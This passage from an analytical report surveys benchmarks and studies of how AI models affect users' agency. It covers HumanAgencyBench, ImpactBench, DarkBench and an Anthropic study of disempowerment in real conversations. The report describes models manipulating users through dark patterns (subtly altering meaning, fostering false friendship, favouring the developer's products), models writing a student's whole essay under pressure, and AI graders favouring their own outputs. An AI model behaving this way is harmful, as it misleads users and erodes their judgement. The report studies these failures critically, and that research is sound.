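Expiry dates address restrictions that stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. In the two-period example, a permanent ban is worth 0. A ban that ends after one period is worth 3 if nobody has learned by then whether the capability is harmful. It is worth 9 if this is known, provided that the regulator renews the ban when the capability proves harmful. An expiry date also gives the regulator a reason to collect evidence, because without new evidence it would have to defend the renewal with the same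 arguments as before.

Officials may renew restrictions out of habit, so the rule should require them to state what they have learned since the last decision. They may also miss a deadline and let a restriction lapse. If a restriction on cyber tools lapses for a week, the provider can restore it, with some damage in the meantime, but after a week without a restriction on help with pathogens, someone may already have the instructions. For the most dangerous capabilities, officials should therefore have to make a public decision by the deadline, and the restriction should stay in place until they do.

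## Measuring whether users keep these abilities

Officials who have to justify renewing a restriction and providers that claim their users are in control both need evidence about what users can do. AI companies usually measure user satisfaction, usage and the AI's accuracy on *benchmarks* (standard sets of test questions). All of these can be high even when users have lost all three abilities.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant about everything, checks none of its answers, doesn't know who runs it and has no other source of help. He gives it five stars because its answers sound right, and he opens it ten times a day because he can't manage without it. The model's 95% score on a legal benchmark would be the same if he had never used it. Another tenant checks important quotations against the official text and has a second assistant she can switch to. She may give the same rating and use the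 product less, in which case the product would appear more successful with the tenant who depends on it.

How well people work with AI is also a poor guide to what they can do alone. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used people's scores from a phase when AI was available to predict their later scores without it. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students adopted AI. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, but a school that looked only at homework would have missed the fall in exam scores.

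### Scoring how models treat their users

Most of the closest existing measurements test a model's behaviour, not the user's abilities. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willingly through action. GPT-4.1 wrote messages from imaginary users, and 500 remained for each behaviour after filtering. OpenAI's o3 graded each model's reply by deducting points from ten. For example, a model lost seven points if it gave a student the final answer when the student had asked only for guidance.

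| Behaviour | What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
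| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Some newer models scored worse than older ones on social boundaries. Three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% or more, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on value manipulation.

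These behaviours cover only part of cognitive sovereignty. The misinformation test measures whether the model catches the user's mistake, but not whether users can catch the model's, as a tenant given a false quotation would need to. None of the tests covers who controls the assistant or how to leave it. Each test consists of a single message. Some of the scoring is also debatable; Sturgeon and colleagues accept, for example, that an experienced user may rather get an immediate answer than a clarifying question.

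*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on 809 criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench and 25 other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in conversations of up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna graded them. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. In learning and skill development, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%.

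One simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. It later refused to invent citations, which protected the essay's accuracy, but the student still missed the practice of writing it.

The simulated users were unusually persistent. Reviewers judged that these users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the conversations sampled, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The scores on criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench (72.7% for desirable behaviours and 45.8% for avoiding harmful ones) can't be compared with the 2025 results because the conversations and scoring were different.

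### Tests for manipulative design

*Dark patterns* are designs that push people to act against their own intentions, often for the company's profit. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke these patterns. Three AI graders found them in 48% of replies on average. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

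Three of the six categories relate directly to these abilities. *Sneaking*, or changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it, appeared in 79% of the relevant replies and creates errors that are hard to spot. *User retention*, or fostering a false sense of friendship, appeared in 77% and could make leaving harder. *Brand bias*, or favouring the developer's own products, appeared in 29% and could mislead someone who asks an assistant which rival to switch to.

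The prompts were adversarial and the models are now old, so these figures are a poor estimate of what users encounter today. Kran and colleagues go too far when they say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, because a model's replies can't show what its developer intended. They also couldn't systematically test the hidden instructions in commercial products, where a property manager would tell its assistant not to mention withholding rent.

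A later benchmark, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), tested six models using 401 examples in seven categories of harm. ImpactBench tests current models on a related criterion, whether they try to draw the user back into conversation. The ten models avoided doing so in 1.7% of conversations (one in 60). That is a poor result, but it comes from a single criterion and three basic scenarios.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) points out that most research on manipulative AI examines models or their designs instead of how users experience them. A model may flatter a user who ignores the flattery, or quietly change the meaning of a sentence for a user who compares the new version with the original.

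### What Anthropic found in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The study looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. It measured potential rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did next.

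Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- *Beliefs.* Failing to correct a minor factual error was mild, validating a questionable belief was moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information was severe.
- *Value judgements.* Occasionally asking for the AI's opinion was mild, regularly treating it as the arbiter of right and wrong was moderate, and systematically handing over moral judgement was severe.
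- *Actions.* Asking for direction on small decisions was mild, regularly delegating significant ones was moderate, and delegating many decisions in different areas of life was severe.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe forms of the other two were rarer. At least moderate potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

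The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their values and often said they regretted it. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but this is good evidence that ratings reflect harm mainly when users notice it.

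Cognitive sovereignty needs a different measurement, though, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people rather than by what they can do. Under their definition, a tenant who could no longer read a statute but kept getting correct answers from an AI would not count as disempowered. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone became more dependent over several months.

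### When an AI or the developer does the grading

An AI grader can rate a million conversations, but it may miss the errors that matter most. On the scale in *Who's in Charge?*, an invented quotation from a statute should count as severe because it is fabricated. A grader that sees only the conversation can't check the quotation against the official text, so it may miss the fabrication as easily as the tenant would.

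Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small error rates can also distort estimates of how often rare outcomes occur. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100,000 conversations are severe, and a grader flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 severe conversations and about 100 that aren't severe, so it reports nearly twice the true rate.

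AI graders may also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical conversations, and each ranked its own conversations higher than outside judges did at all four lengths tested. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs that some models also favour others from the same family. The two highest-scoring models in ImpactBench were GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Luna was the grader. They may deserve their ranking, but it would be more convincing if the grader came from another company.

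Hiding the source of each answer may help. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), graders stopped favouring their own work when they judged material with no recognisable style and no author's name. Labelling the material as the grader's own raised its scores, even when the label was false. Real conversations have a style, so removing names may not be enough. As another safeguard, Sturgeon and colleagues repeated most of their evaluation with three other graders, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

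Human graders disagree too. When 468 people rated replies from HumanAgencyBench, o3 agreed with their average more closely than individual people agreed with the average of the others. In 83.3% of ImpactBench cases, most of the outside experts reviewing the conversation agreed with the AI grader. AI grading therefore seems good enough to decide whether a model showed a certain behaviour, but it can't establish whether a person would have noticed an error.

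A developer that studies its own product has data nobody else can get, but it also chooses what to measure and whether to publish. Anthropic did publish a somewhat unflattering finding, that disempowerment potential in rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. They also published their grading instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis. Until some do, nobody can tell whether Claude's users are better or worse off than ChatGPT's.

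### Four tests of the users themselves

The tests in the table combine methods from existing research and are not an established standard. Each test measures people and needs a comparison group to show what effect the product had.

| Test | Unit | Comparison group | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors in the assistant's answers | Share of planted errors that users catch, and share of correct answers they reject | People who check the same answers in a plain document | Plant obvious errors, or show testers extra warnings |
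| Ask users who can change the answers | Right choices minus wrong ones | People who have never used the product | Explain it just before the quiz |
| Move users to another provider | Days until they work as well as before, and share who never do | Users who stay and do the same tasks | Choose light users, or a new service that runs the same model |
| Repeat a task without AI after months of use | Change in each person's unaided score | People randomly assigned to go without AI in the meantime | Test skills that the product doesn't replace |

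**Planted errors.** Researchers can plant errors in an AI's answers to estimate *d* and *f*, the rates at which users flag wrong and correct answers. The errors should be about as rare as in normal use, because people who find one in every five answers will become more alert. If one answer in 50 is wrong, each participant has to read about 50 answers to see one error. Researchers would need about 385 such participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a group that catches 40% of errors and one that catches 50%. In legal work, they should use closed cases so that nobody files a planted error in court.

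**Knowledge of control.** Suppose a quiz asks tenants which of five parties can change the answers of their property manager's AI assistant, and only the manager and the model's provider can. Each correct pick adds a point and each wrong pick subtracts one, so a tenant who picks only those two scores 2, and one who picks all five scores −1. The answer key is the hard part, because only the companies may know who has control. Researchers could repeat the quiz a month later and add a practical question, such as whom to contact if the assistant's answer omits a legal remedy.

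**Switching.** The average time users take to recover after switching assistants can mislead if it leaves out people who never recover. If 60 of 100 users return to their earlier standard after an average of four days and the other 40 are still struggling a month later, a company could truthfully advertise a four-day recovery. It should report both figures, along with how well people worked before the switch, because an assistant that hardly helped anyone is easy to leave. Volunteers may be less attached to their assistant than most users, so researchers should choose participants at random where they can and record who refuses.

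**Unaided work.** *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes an informal test of how specialists work without AI. Over several months, its researchers followed specialists using an AI tool to plan radiotherapy, and asked a couple of them to create a plan without it. One user said she had become slower without the tool. The test involved too few people and had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much skill they had lost by using the AI.

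Randomised tests of this kind are feasible over short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people did worse and gave up more readily when they lost access to AI after only 10 to 15 minutes of using it. That may reflect a brief loss of motivation, so a test after months of use is still needed. Most employers wouldn't ban AI for half their staff for that long, but they could randomly assign people to different amounts of unaided practice. They would also need to test people who leave the company or stop using the product, since those people may have coped worst.

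Averaging the four results into one score would be a mistake, because a provider could then make up for a product that nobody can leave by adding a good explanation of who controls it.

### Who would run the tests and publish the results

Governments don't collect this information either. Tran found that indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank cover areas such as research spending, broadband, skills and policy, but largely don't measure correction or feasible exit. Tran notes that a count of researchers doesn't show whether expertise survives a procurement cycle. The lack of data doesn't prove that countries lack these capacities, but a government can rank highly without knowing whether its housing offices could replace their AI supplier.

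Providers would gain from publishing some results. One that shows official texts next to its quotations could advertise that its users catch more errors, but it would have to admit that its product makes them. A provider that shows no ads might do well on the quiz about control. Established companies have little reason to show how quickly users can leave, though a newcomer would like to show that switching to its product is quick. Hardly any provider benefits from measuring lost skills, except perhaps one that sells to schools and can show that pupils do well without its product.

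Companies could also run many tests and publish only the best result. If a product has no real effect, a company that runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one result that looks like a success. To prevent this, a company could register each test publicly in advance and commit to publishing the outcome.

Outsiders can do much of this measuring. A consumer organisation could plant errors in copies of an assistant's answers and quiz users without the provider's help. Paying the 770 participants in the planted-error example $20 each would cost about $15,000. Employers and professional bodies are better placed to test unaided work because they can follow the same people for months. A housing office could require a trial move to another supplier before it signs a contract. Only a regulator or an auditor with access to the hidden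 instructions could reliably check the answers about control.

Anyone who publishes a test also has to decide whether developers should train their models on it. Kran and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to train dark patterns out of models, but Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not treat scores on theirs as targets. Developers can tune models to public tests, so the organisers of a planted-error test could publish their method and old questions but keep the current errors secret until the round ends, as examination boards do.
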